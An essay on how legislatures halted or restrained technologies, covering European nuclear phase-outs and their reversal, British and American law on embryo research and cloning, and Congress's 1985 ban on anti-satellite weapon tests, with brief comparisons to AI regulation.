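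Legislatures have also banned nuclear power without an accident to prompt them. Austria's referendum came five months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Denmark's resolution came a year before the explosion at Chernobyl. Chernobyl strengthened both decisions. Its fallout reached Denmark, where farmers had to keep cows indoors for weeks, and the disaster ended any serious prospect of reviving Austria's Zwentendorf plant.

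An accident isn't enough by itself to end a nuclear program. France, Britain and Finland kept theirs after Fukushima. Opponents there had neither a legislative majority ready to vote for a phase-out nor an earlier phase-out law they could quickly restore.

### What locked the decisions in

| Country | Basis of the decision | What reversal requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum and law of 1978, constitutional law of 1999 | Two thirds of the National Council | Ban in force |
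| Denmark | Resolution of 1985, later a ban in the electricity law | Simple majority | Ban in force, under review |
| Germany | Law of 2011 | Simple majority, and plants to run | Phase-out complete |
| Sweden | Referendum and resolution of 1980, law of 1997 | Simple majority, found in 2010 | Phase-out repealed |

Austria's ban has the strongest legal protection, but that is only part of why it has survived. Once the owners had sold the fuel and the staff had left for other jobs, nobody in Austria earned money from nuclear power or had much reason to fight for it. The main parties had also all voted for the ban, so none had a record of opposing it to defend.

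The Danish case shows more clearly that a decision can last without legal protection. Any majority could have withdrawn the resolution, and none did for 40 years. The sites were gone, and a wind industry with its own exports and employees had grown in place of a nuclear one. When a small right-wing party proposed reversing the decision, it complained that the 1985 resolution had in practice ended public funding for nuclear research (Christensen, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2022, *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om, at offentlig energiplanlægning tilrettelægges ud fra, at atomkraft kan anvendes*). If so, the decision also left fewer Danes with the expertise to argue against it.

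Germany in 2002 had none of these advantages. The plants were running and profitable, one half of the party system had passed the law over the other half's opposition, and most of the closures were many years away, so the companies had good reason to wait for a friendlier government. In 2011 almost every party voted for the exit, and each closure after that left the industry with less to gain from the next election. Dismantling the plants then made the exit hard to reverse, which the 2002 law could not do. In October 2025 the owner demolished the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, in Bavaria, where the last reactor had closed at the end of 2021.

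### Sweden's reversal

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot involved giving up nuclear power eventually. Parliament then decided that the country should close its reactors by 2010, but it let companies finish the ones under construction. Nuclear power came to supply about half of Sweden's electricity.

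Politicians forced only two reactors to close, in 1999 and 2005. Both were at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometers from Copenhagen, and Danish governments had campaigned against them for years. The private owner of the first received a share in another nuclear plant in partial compensation. Replacing the remaining reactors would have been far more expensive, and politicians became less committed to the deadline as it approached. In June 2010 the Swedish parliament repealed the phase-out by 174 votes to 172 and allowed new reactors to replace old ones at existing sites. The majority was even narrower than the German one a few months later, but the repeal remained in force after the Fukushima accident. The center-left did not restore the ban when it returned to government in 2014.

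Money has mattered more than legal permission to build. Owners closed four more reactors in Sweden between 2015 and 2020, because electricity was cheap and they paid a special tax on nuclear capacity. More than 15 years after the repeal, companies are still planning the first new reactor. Parliament has therefore gone well beyond lifting the ban. On June 15, 2026, it voted to allow plants along more of the coast, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026). Ten days later, the government decided that the state would become part-owner of Videberg Kraft, the company planning reactors at Ringhals, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026). Olesen and colleagues put the state guarantees at 400 billion kronor.

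Investors also remember that Swedish politicians have changed their minds before. In October 2025 the government appointed an inquiry into compensating owners if a future decision ends their projects. The aim was to give owners more predictability and lower their risk, according to the inquiry's terms of reference (Regeringskansliet, 2025). The first report, Kärnkraftsersättningsutredningen's *Rätt till ersättning vid avveckling av kärnkraft på grund av politiska beslut* (2026), covers reactors that haven't yet started operating. World Nuclear News' *Sweden looks to protect nuclear investors from political U-turns* reports that the assignment came from an agreement between the governing parties and the Sweden Democrats, the nationalist party that supported them in parliament.

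Unlike Austria's law, such a law would make nuclear power harder to abandon. A later parliament could still forbid reactors, but it would know the cost in advance and have to explain it to taxpayers. Cunnane (2026) reports in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* that the incoming coalition of four center-right parties has agreed to keep the strong focus on nuclear power.

The revival has brought Barsebäck back into Danish politics. In June 2026 Nordic Baseload Power applied for Swedish state aid to build two large reactors there, across the strait from Denmark and beyond the reach of the Danish ban. The site's owner says it won't provide the land. In a Danish survey of about 1,000 people, 39.5% were worried about the plan, according to nuclear-news' *Poll shows many Danes worried about planned nuclear reactors at Barsebäck* (2026).

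### The argument over emissions and prices

Critics' strongest evidence against the phase-outs comes from Germany. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, at an estimated cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They judged that the reduced risk of an accident could not plausibly justify this cost. By this estimate, the harm in a single year exceeded the total Germany paid the reactors' owners.

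Defenders of the phase-out note that, over a longer period, renewables grew from about 17% of German electricity production in 2010 to just over half in 2023, while coal fell from more than 40% to about a quarter. The phase-out may have encouraged some of the investment in renewables. But electricity from the closed reactors could have replaced coal or gas in the meantime, so the growth of renewables doesn't refute the economists' finding. Germany could have cut its emissions sooner by closing coal plants first.

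The evidence on prices is weaker on both sides. The Danish motion of 2022 blamed high energy prices on European countries closing fossil-fuel plants without stable alternatives. Olesen and colleagues reply that Danish businesses paid the third-lowest electricity prices in the European Union, a third less than in France, which relies on nuclear power. But taxes differ between countries, and Denmark can import hydropower from Norway and both hydropower and nuclear power from Sweden. Danish prices are therefore weak evidence of what electricity would cost in a country without such neighbors.

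Building costs are a better argument for the defenders. Finland's newest reactor at Olkiluoto opened 14 years late and France's at Flamanville 12 years late, and Olesen and colleagues estimate that such plants cost three to four times their budgets. Those building costs don't apply to keeping a paid-for reactor running, so the criticism of Germany's closures is much stronger than the case for starting a nuclear industry in Denmark.

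Supporters of a Danish program hope to avoid these overruns with small modular reactors, which factories would produce in series. In April 2025 the Liberals, one of Denmark's governing parties, announced their support for lifting the ban, according to DOI's *The Liberal Party wants to lift the 40-year ban on nuclear power* (2025). On May 14 parliament adopted a compromise that declared conventional nuclear power irrelevant for Denmark but noted that the government would study the new types and the consequences of lifting the ban. This did not end the ban, although many news reports treated it as doing so. *Kommissorium for analyse af nye atomkraftteknologier* (2026), the energy ministry's plan for the study, states that the analysis will not itself start any new initiative. The plan counts about 80 designs, of which only a few are in operation.

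Lars Aagaard, then the energy minister, said in January 2026 that sun and wind "cannot stand alone," according to AFP's *Denmark mulls small nuclear reactors, lifting of 1985 nuke ban* (2026). But a month earlier, DOI (2025) had quoted him as saying that, as far as he knew, investors were "not queuing up." About 55% of Danes now view nuclear power favorably, Nuclear Engineering International reports. VedvarendeEnergi (2026), the environmental group to which two of the campaigners belong, warns that changing the 1985 decision would encourage private companies to seek permission to build plants while Denmark still has no proven site for the waste.

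In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but his coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contains no plan to reopen the closed plants. Austria's position has changed the least. A Freedom Party speaker in the Austrian Parliament recently rejected nuclear power stations of any size while the waste problem remains unsolved, and asked only that the country keep research open. In a 2025 motion by Gewessler, *Eintreten gegen Atomkraft auf EU-Ebene*, the Greens demanded that the government resist nuclear subsidies at the European level.

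Other European countries are moving toward repeal. Belgium's parliament scrapped its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's lower house passed an enabling law for nuclear power in June 2026 (Couture and van de Wiel, *The Nuclear Renaissance*, 2026). The Swiss parliament voted the same month to lift a ban on new plants that 58.2% of voters had approved in 2017. But the Greens have announced a referendum against the repeal, so voters will probably decide (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). The upper house has asked for a report on the cost of new plants by the end of the year, before that vote.

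## Human embryo research and cloning in Britain and the United States

Research on human embryos is harder to find than a nuclear plant because it needs little more than a laboratory and eggs or embryos donated by patients. Private money can also pay for it. Since 1990, British law has made embryo research a crime unless a public authority has licensed it. Since 1996, the US Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos, but no federal law stops a private laboratory from doing it.

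Both legislatures were responding to the same science. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and researchers wanted to study the spare ones and sometimes create others. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* notes that IVF was largely unregulated in Britain at the time.

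### The Warnock committee

In July 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies on the new techniques. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister at the time, later told Parliament that there had not yet been wide public controversy (Hansard, 1990). In 1984 the committee recommended that Parliament forbid embryo research without a license from a new public body, and that nobody keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

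At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form. Before then, nobody can tell which cells will become the fetus and which the placenta, and the embryo can still split into twins. BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* adds that the embryo's three basic layers form at about this stage. These facts support a limit near two weeks, but the committee admitted that development is continuous and that the biological evidence didn't point to one exact day. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days.

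### A majority for a ban

Many MPs opposed research on embryos even in the first 14 days. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative health minister who now sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill that would have allowed doctors to create or keep an embryo outside the body only to help a named woman have a child. Two doctors would apply to the government, which would have to approve the application. In the debate of February 15, 1985, printed in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985), Powell based his case on the "revulsion and repugnance" he had felt on reading the Warnock report. He was also indignant that MPs might leave such a judgment to a body of experts deciding case by case. He did not dispute that research might bring medical benefits, and he thought it probably impossible to say when a human being begins.

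Opponents of embryo research presented the last part of a petition with 2 million signatures that morning. The Commons then approved the bill in principle at its second reading by 238 votes to 66, with support from several parties. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that Powell had probably destroyed the Warnock report's chance of becoming the basis of a law.

The bill never became law because it ran out of time. It was a private member's bill, which an MP introduces without the government's backing. Such bills get only a few Fridays a year, so opponents can defeat one by talking until the time runs out. On June 7 Andrew Bowden, a Conservative, tried to let the House sit for as long as the bill needed, through the weekend if necessary. Labour's Dennis Skinner used up much of the day with a debate on a by-election. Michael Foot, a former Labour leader, argued that if Bowden succeeded,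 the supporters of every private member's bill would copy him. Foot was still speaking at half past two, when the debate had to stop (Hansard, 1985).

The government could have rescued the bill by giving it extra time. But The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reports that most of the Cabinet had abstained, and describes ministers as too divided to intervene. Ken Hargreaves, another Conservative, proposed a ban again in 1986 and complained, according to Hansard, that a minority was using tactics that thwarted the will of Parliament.

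### From 66 votes to 364

Supporters of research used the delay well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied the 14-day limit before any law required it, much as American biologists had restrained their own work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Scientists and patients founded a campaign called Progress, which encouraged people with infertility or inherited diseases to write to MPs. Many scientists also began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" during its first two weeks, which opponents regarded as a way of avoiding the moral question.

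The government consulted the public twice and published its plans in 1987. Its bill, introduced in the House of Lords in late 1989, contained two versions of one clause, one allowing research under license and the other prohibiting it. Ministers took no collective position and let their party's members vote as they liked. The Lords voted to allow research, and the Commons voted on the question on April 23, 1990.

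Clarke, now health secretary, opened that debate by saying that "there is no law on the subject" of embryo research. Researchers could legally try to clone a person or cross humans with animals, and only the voluntary system discouraged them. He listed five purposes for research, including treating infertility and understanding the causes of miscarriage, which ended about 100,000 British pregnancies a year. Another MP, David Steel, had received a letter that morning from the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. She pointed out that even if the law protected embryos in the laboratory, parents could still choose abortion later in pregnancy.

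Four days earlier, doctors in London had published a report of the first pregnancies from embryos tested for sex. The testing allowed couples to avoid having children with diseases that affect only boys, and it gave the campaign a timely success to cite. Ann Winterton, a Conservative who opposed embryo research, replied in a motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), that such testing would stay legal under a ban. Clarke confirmed this but said the test's inventors would argue that they couldn't have developed it without the research she wanted to stop.

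The Commons voted 364 to 193 against banning embryo research, and then 362 to 189 to approve the licensing clause, according to Hansard. The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote* gives the first result as 366 to 195, apparently because it includes each side's two tellers.

Support for the ban had fallen by only 45 votes since 1985, while opposition had risen by 298. The two lists of names show that more than 50 MPs who had supported Powell's bill now voted for research, including John Major, Douglas Hurd and Paddy Ashdown. But most of the increase came from MPs who hadn't voted in 1985 or had entered Parliament since. Fewer than half of all MPs had voted on Powell's bill that Friday in 1985, so his majority was poor evidence of what the whole House thought.

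The choice before MPs had also changed. In 1985 an MP who disliked unregulated research could vote only for a ban or for leaving things as they were. By 1990 the alternative to a ban was a licensing system with criminal penalties, and the voluntary authority had been running a version of it for five years. That probably made it easier for MPs with doubts to vote for research.

### How the 1990 Act works

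In *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence*, Hammond Browning (2015) describes the Warnock report as the basis of British law on the subject. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 prohibits creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a license, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Powell had pointed out in 1985 that even a law allowing research would need such a prohibition, because "in order to permit, it would also be necessary to prohibit."

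The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grants the licenses and inspects the laboratories. The health secretary appoints its members for up to three years at a time, according to RRM Academy's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of the other members can be. A research license covers one project. The HFEA can grant it only if the work seems necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the law and the researchers need human embryos to do it. The people whose eggs and sperm made the embryos must have consented.

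The HFEA can't license anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as appearing no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting any time the embryo spends frozen. Keeping an embryo longer is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Ian Paisley, a unionist MP, wanted the health secretary to be directly answerable for these decisions. Clarke answered that ministers would then face constant political arguments over medical questions. Under the Act, Parliament sets the limit and the permitted purposes, and the HFEA judges individual projects. Recent proposals to license AI developers would need a similar division of responsibility.

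### Why the 14-day limit held, and who wants to change it

A limit set in days is easy to enforce. A laboratory records when it mixed the egg and sperm, and an inspector can check the record without deciding when life begins. A law that protected embryos from the moment they became persons would have better matched what many MPs were arguing about, but inspectors would have faced the same argument at every inspection. The researchers had also already accepted the limit, and a laboratory that broke it would have risked losing the license for all its work.

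Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the rule may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". When Parliament adopted it, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days, so it barely restricted anyone.

She is right about the first 25 years, but the limit began to matter in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 13 days. Both teams stopped before the limit, although no American law required the New York team to do so. Since then, British scientists have asked Parliament to change the rule rather than looking for ways around it. The limit has therefore been tested and has held, but only for about ten years.

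Researchers want to study embryos between the second and fourth weeks, when the heart and nervous system begin to form and some miscarriages and birth defects originate. The HFEA recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended 30 days after a review that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replies that the public supports research into miscarriage and stillbirth, and that scientists have to study the stages when these problems arise. Only Parliament can change the law to adopt either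 recommendation.

### The American rider of 1996

The United States came close to adopting a similar rule before Britain did. In 1979 a federal ethics board found IVF research acceptable under certain conditions, including a 14-day limit. But the board's mandate expired in 1980, and because federal rules required its approval for each grant, the government funded no such research for more than a decade. Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. The next year an expert panel advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund some embryo research, and President Clinton accepted most of its advice but refused to pay for creating embryos.

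Republicans then won control of Congress. In January 1996 two of them, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, attached a rider to the spending law that covered NIH. The rider bars using the law's money to create human embryos for research, or to do research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more than a very low risk. Congress has renewed it ever since, under both parties.

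The rider did not prevent the field's most important discovery. In November 1998, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. The work destroyed embryos, so Thomson did it without federal money, in a separate laboratory that the company Geron helped to pay for in return for commercial rights.

Government lawyers concluded in 1999 that NIH could still pay for research on the cells afterward, because the cells were not themselves embryos. President George W. Bush limited this funding in 2001 to cells that already existed, and President Obama removed the limit in 2009. Two researchers sued, and in 2010 a judge ruled that the rider forbade the funding and briefly stopped it. An appeals court disagreed in 2011 because it found the wording ambiguous. California's voters had already approved $3 billion for stem cell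 research in 2004, much of it for work that the federal government wouldn't support.

### Two majorities against cloning and no ban

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell, so the embryo had the adult's genes. If the same method worked in humans, a doctor could transfer a cloned embryo to a woman's womb in the hope of producing a baby. A researcher could instead let the embryo develop for a few days and then take stem cells that would match the patient who had supplied the genes.

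Almost nobody in Congress defended cloning to produce babies, but members disagreed about whether to allow cloning embryos for research. A broad ban would have made it a crime to create any cloned human embryo, while a narrow one would have prohibited only attempts to start a pregnancy with one.

| Date | Chamber and question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 11, 1998 | Senate: end debate on whether to take up a broad ban | 42–54 | Failed, 60 needed |
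| July 31, 2001 | House: adopt a narrow ban instead | 178–249 | Failed |
| July 31, 2001 | House: pass the broad ban | 265–162 | Passed |
| February 27, 2003 | House: adopt a narrow ban instead | 174–231 | Failed |
| February 27, 2003 | House: pass the broad ban | 241–155 | Passed |
| June 6, 2007 | House: pass a narrow ban | 204–213 | Failed |

Supporters of the broad ban had a practical argument as well as a moral one. Once laboratories held cloned embryos, they said, nobody could stop a doctor from secretly implanting one, and a court could hardly order an abortion afterward. Many also objected that the narrow ban would in effect require researchers to destroy every cloned embryo. Opponents of the broad ban didn't want scientists imprisoned, for up to ten years under the House bills, for research that might help patients.

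In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, proposed the broad ban. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed the narrow one with two Republicans, Arlen Specter and Orrin Hatch. Hatch opposed abortion, but didn't regard an embryo in a dish as equivalent to one in the womb. Neither side could count on the 60 votes it needed to end debate, and in June 2002 Senate leaders failed to agree on how to hold the votes. Bush's bioethics council offered a compromise that July. Ten of its 17 members recommended a permanent ban on cloning babies and a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, but that didn't win a majority in the Senate either.

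Both sides preferred no law to the other side's law. This was clearest in the 2007 vote, when opponents of cloning helped defeat a bill against cloning babies because it would have left cloning for research legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says nobody may attempt to clone a person without its permission, and some states have their own bans, but Congress still hasn't passed one.

Britain was divided in the same way but still passed a law. Ministers had proposed adding serious disease to the list of permitted research purposes, which would also allow licensed research on cloned embryos. The Commons debated the proposal in December 2000 (Christian Institute, *Human Cloning vote*). In January 2001, David Alton, a longtime opponent of embryo research, asked the Lords to wait for a committee's report, but lost the vote by 212 to 92 (UK Parliament, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology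 (Research Purposes) Regulations 2000*, 2001). That November, a court ruled that the 1990 Act didn't cover cloned embryos because they weren't created by fertilization. Within three weeks, Parliament banned implanting such an embryo in a woman. It could leave research out of that law because it had already voted on the issue, and higher courts soon confirmed that the HFEA's licensing powers covered cloned embryos.

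### A rider that reaches private clinics

In December 2015 Congress attached a different rider to the law that funds the FDA. Gene-editing tools had recently made it practical to change an embryo's DNA, and any child born from such an embryo could pass the change on. Drug law already requires anyone testing such a treatment on patients to apply to the FDA first, and a trial may normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The rider forbids the agency to acknowledge applications for trials involving heritable changes to embryos. The law treats these applications as never received, so the 30-day period does not start and the trials cannot legally begin.

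The 1996 rider affects only laboratories that want federal money, but this rider stops privately funded trials too. It works because the law already requires permission for such trials, and Congress took away the agency's means of granting it. The rider doesn't affect editing an embryo in a dish. When a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill in 2019, the full Appropriations Committee put it back within weeks.

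The rider also blocks a treatment for women who carry diseases in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Doctors move the mother's main genes into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. The British Parliament approved the technique in February 2015, by 382 to 128 in the Commons, and the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle to use it case by case. The clinic reported the first eight births in 2025. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a boy after a similar procedure, having transferred the embryo in Mexico.

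### Private work and where it went

Only the British system controls what private laboratories do with embryos. In 2016 the HFEA allowed Kathy Niakan's team in London to edit genes in donated embryos, provided the team destroyed the embryos within 14 days. A team in Oregon did similar experiments at about the same time without federal money. It had its university committees' approval but needed no federal license. Both teams published in 2017. Careful scientists may therefore behave much the same in both countries, and the legal difference matters most for laboratories that don't want to be careful.

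The British Act has lasted 36 years and the 1996 rider 30, although Congress could have dropped the rider from any year's spending bill. The rider's opponents found it easier to argue about what it meant than to fight over it in a bill that also funded cancer research.

Clarke had predicted in 1990 that if Parliament banned embryo research, scientists would study something else or go abroad. The American experience only partly supports this. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell researcher, left California for Cambridge in 2001, but most of the work that federal money couldn't support moved to American companies, charities and state programs. Lynne Jones, a Labour MP, argued in *Fertilisation and Embryology Bill* (2008) that strict regulation had kept the public's confidence and made Britain attractive to researchers. She also said that the Medical Research Council had spent over £14 million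 on stem cells in 2005/6, about 60% of it on embryonic ones. Such funding may have attracted scientists at least as much as the regulation did.

Opponents of the 1990 Act say that licensing made embryo research respectable when it was supposed to limit it. In *Key Speeches by David Alton*, Alton says that by 2007, 2 million embryos had been destroyed or experimented on since the Act, and the government was proposing to allow embryos that were part animal. Parliament allowed them the next year. Alton's total includes embryos that fertility clinics discarded, so it is a poor measure of how much research was done. But the list of permitted purposes has grown, and the HFEA itself now wants to double the time limit.

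The Act's defenders answer that all this research was legal before 1990, without any limit. That is true, but the Commons had voted for a ban in 1985, so it is also fair to compare the Act with a ban, and by that standard it permitted a great deal. Powell's fear that MPs would surrender the decision to experts has mostly not come true. Parliament voted on cloning research, part-animal embryos and mitochondrial treatment, and the experts have not been able to change the 14-day limit without Parliament.

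The American rider has critics on both sides. Patients' groups and scientists complain that it delayed useful research and forced laboratories to buy duplicate equipment to avoid using federally funded equipment on cells that were ineligible for federal funding. Opponents of embryo research want more than the rider provides, because it keeps taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos but doesn't protect embryos in private laboratories. Because NIH can't fund the work, it also can't impose conditions on it, and a company that grew a human embryo for 20 days would break no federal law.

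## Anti-satellite weapon tests, 1984 to 1988

A spending rider can stop weapons work more completely than embryo research, because the government is the only buyer of the weapons. In December 1985 Congress used a spending law to ban tests of a new anti-satellite weapon against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed testing its own.

Congress had rarely refused a president an advanced weapon. It came close on August 6, 1969, over Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors that President Nixon wanted for protecting American missile bases. The Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment against it from Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican. The tie defeated the amendment and Safeguard went ahead, though the Army finished only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had publicly criticized missile defense in the late 1960s,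 and both took up anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s.

### The two weapons

The Soviet weapon was a satellite, put into orbit by a large SS-9 rocket. It approached its target by radar, usually over two orbits, and exploded. Sweet's *Anti-satellite treaties*, a November 1984 article for physicists, cites a count by John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group. By his count, the weapon succeeded in five of seven tests between 1968 and 1971, but a heat-seeking version failed in at least five of six. The last test was in 1982. The next year the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, declared a moratorium and implied that it would end if the United States began testing in space.

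President Ford ordered the development of an American anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, two days before leaving office. President Carter continued the work while negotiating with Moscow for a ban. According to Townsend's *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban*, the two sides had a draft treaty by June 1979 but still disagreed about several points, including a Soviet demand that any halt to testing cover the Space Shuttle. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. President Reagan then decided to put the weapon into service.

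An F-15 fighter would release a two-stage missile carrying a homing device shaped like a tin can. *Antisatellite Systems* describes how the device found a satellite by its heat, steered with small rocket motors and destroyed the satellite by colliding with it. The American weapon was faster and more flexible than the Soviet one, but both could reach only low orbits, where reconnaissance satellites fly. Most American satellites for military communications and nuclear attack warning were much higher.

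### Scientists in congressional offices

Reagan's officials said nobody could verify a treaty against such weapons. In 1983 two groups of scientists tried to prove them wrong by writing one. A committee of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which included Bethe, Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a model treaty, and Pike wrote another. Congressional aides began meeting regularly with lobbyists and outside experts in the office of Joe Moakley, a Massachusetts Democrat.

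Some physicists worked directly for Congress on fellowships from the American Physical Society. One of them, James Treglio, joined the staff of Senator Paul Tsongas, another Massachusetts Democrat, and arranged for the Union of Concerned Scientists to present its case to the Foreign Relations Committee. Tsongas said later that his office would never have been competitive on the issue without the fellows. Sweet suggests that members who learned quickly had an advantage because few knew anything about the subject in 1983.

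Other physicists thought a treaty was pointless or impossible. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued that any country with long-range missiles could already attack satellites. Herbert York, who had run defense research under Eisenhower and Kennedy, thought satellites were becoming too useful in war for an enemy to leave them alone. Treaty supporters conceded that some ability to attack satellites would remain, but they wanted to prevent a race to build better weapons.

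The administration said it needed the weapon to deter Soviet attacks on American satellites and to destroy Soviet satellites that tracked American ships. The Navy undermined the second reason. *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World* (Hunter, 1995), a thesis by an Air Force major, describes a hearing in March 1983 at which a defense research official called the tracking satellites a serious threat to aircraft carriers. An admiral disagreed the same day. Hunter suspects that the Navy was unenthusiastic because the weapon belonged to the Air Force. Naval leaders later came to support it.

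Congress also got advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment. In January 1984 the office held a workshop for Senator Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican who wanted talks with Moscow. *Workshop on Arms Control in Space* (1984) lists George Brown, the California Democrat who led the campaign in the House, among the participants. The participants gave little support to the idea that the United States needed such a weapon for deterrence. The office's full study, published in September 1985, was more cautious. It found that the Soviet tracking satellites were only a limited threat in peacetime numbers, but that ships would find it harder to evade them if Moscow launched more in a crisis. It did not recommend either the weapon or a treaty, because the choice depended on what kind of war people expected.

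### From a unanimous vote to a ban

In July 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 0 for an amendment by Tsongas that restricted tests against objects in space. The unanimity is misleading, because Tsongas had weakened the amendment to win over Henry Jackson, the senator who had defended the supersonic airliner. He agreed to leave laser tests unrestricted and to require only that the president express willingness to negotiate. Supporters thought they had surprised the White House. The administration then persuaded the House of Representatives to reject the amendment, but the conference committee kept it.

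The House went further in May 1984, voting to forbid tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union tested first. Al Gore, then a Tennessee representative, added a provision that a test by any other foreign power would also lift the ban. Brown's cosponsor was Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Gore was one of several Democrats with moderate views on arms control who helped them win. The Senate preferred to let the president test once he had certified that he was seeking limits in good faith. The final law delayed tests until March 1985 and then allowed three.

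The two chambers disagreed again in 1985. In May the Senate rejected a moratorium proposed by John Kerry of Massachusetts by 50 to 35, according to Voteview. On June 26 the House approved Brown's ban by 229 to 193. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House* (1985) reports that Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, called the existing situation, in which neither country was testing, "tacit arms control". Ken Kramer, a Colorado Republican, replied that a player who gives up his marbles before the game has no chance of winning it, meaning that Moscow would have no reason to sign a treaty if Congress had already given it what it wanted.

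Reagan made the required certification on August 20. The Air Force had planned the test for September 4 but delayed it until September 13 because the law required 15 days' notice to Congress (Grier, 2009, *Project Spike The Flying Tomato*). The missile hit and destroyed Solwind, an aging research satellite.

Three months later, on December 19, Congress banned further tests of this kind. Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 178* summarizes the condition in Brown's June amendment as "unless the President certifies that the Soviet Union has resumed ASAT tests", and the December law followed the same principle. Republicans had expected the Senate's version to prevail again. But the ban was part of a catch-all spending bill, which probably helped it pass, since Reagan couldn't veto the bill without also rejecting money for much of the government.

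The table shows how the limits changed, according to Hunter and *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study. A federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Limit on tests against objects in space | Tests of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Only if the president certified that he was seeking a treaty and that testing was necessary | None |
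| 1985 | None before March 1, 1985, then up to three after a certification | One |
| 1986 | None unless the Soviet Union tested | None |
| 1987 and 1988 | The same, renewed each year | None |

### A halt that depended on the other side

The condition addressed a common objection to restraint, that a rival will continue anyway, which people now also raise about AI and China. If the Soviet Union had tested, the president could have certified it and the Air Force could have resumed testing at once. Congress could set this condition without a treaty or Moscow's agreement.

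The Soviet Union's reasons for not testing are less clear. Before the September test, a Soviet press agency had warned that the moratorium would have to end if the United States hit a target in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a ‘Star Wars’ Threat of Own*. The United States hit one, and the Soviet Union still didn't resume testing, so American restraint can't fully explain Soviet restraint. The Soviet weapon often failed, and further Soviet tests would have helped Reagan justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile defense program that Moscow was trying to stop.

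The condition worked because each country could detect the other's tests. A test against an object in space involves a launch, a close approach and usually a cloud of fragments, and both countries tracked such events with radar. Stored weapons are much harder to count. The Soviet interceptor needed a very large modified missile, with support facilities that satellites could recognize, but the American weapon was so small that once the Air Force had fully tested it, Soviet observers could hardly have checked whether it was deployed. Treglio recalled that senators and their aides wanted to slow the program before it reached that point.

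The White House had raised several objections in a March 1984 report. It argued that Moscow could hide a few interceptors, because it launched them on a type of rocket it also used for other missions. The United States relied on a small number of satellites, so even a little cheating might do great damage. And if both sides stopped testing, only the Soviet Union would have a thoroughly tested weapon. The first two objections apply mainly to a ban on owning the weapons. A ban on testing doesn't require anyone to find hidden stocks, and the experts at the 1984 workshop agreed that it would make a reliable new weapon much harder to develop. The third objection was stronger, since the American weapon had hit a satellite only once. AuCoin answered that the Soviet system was "as nearly useless as a weapon can be".

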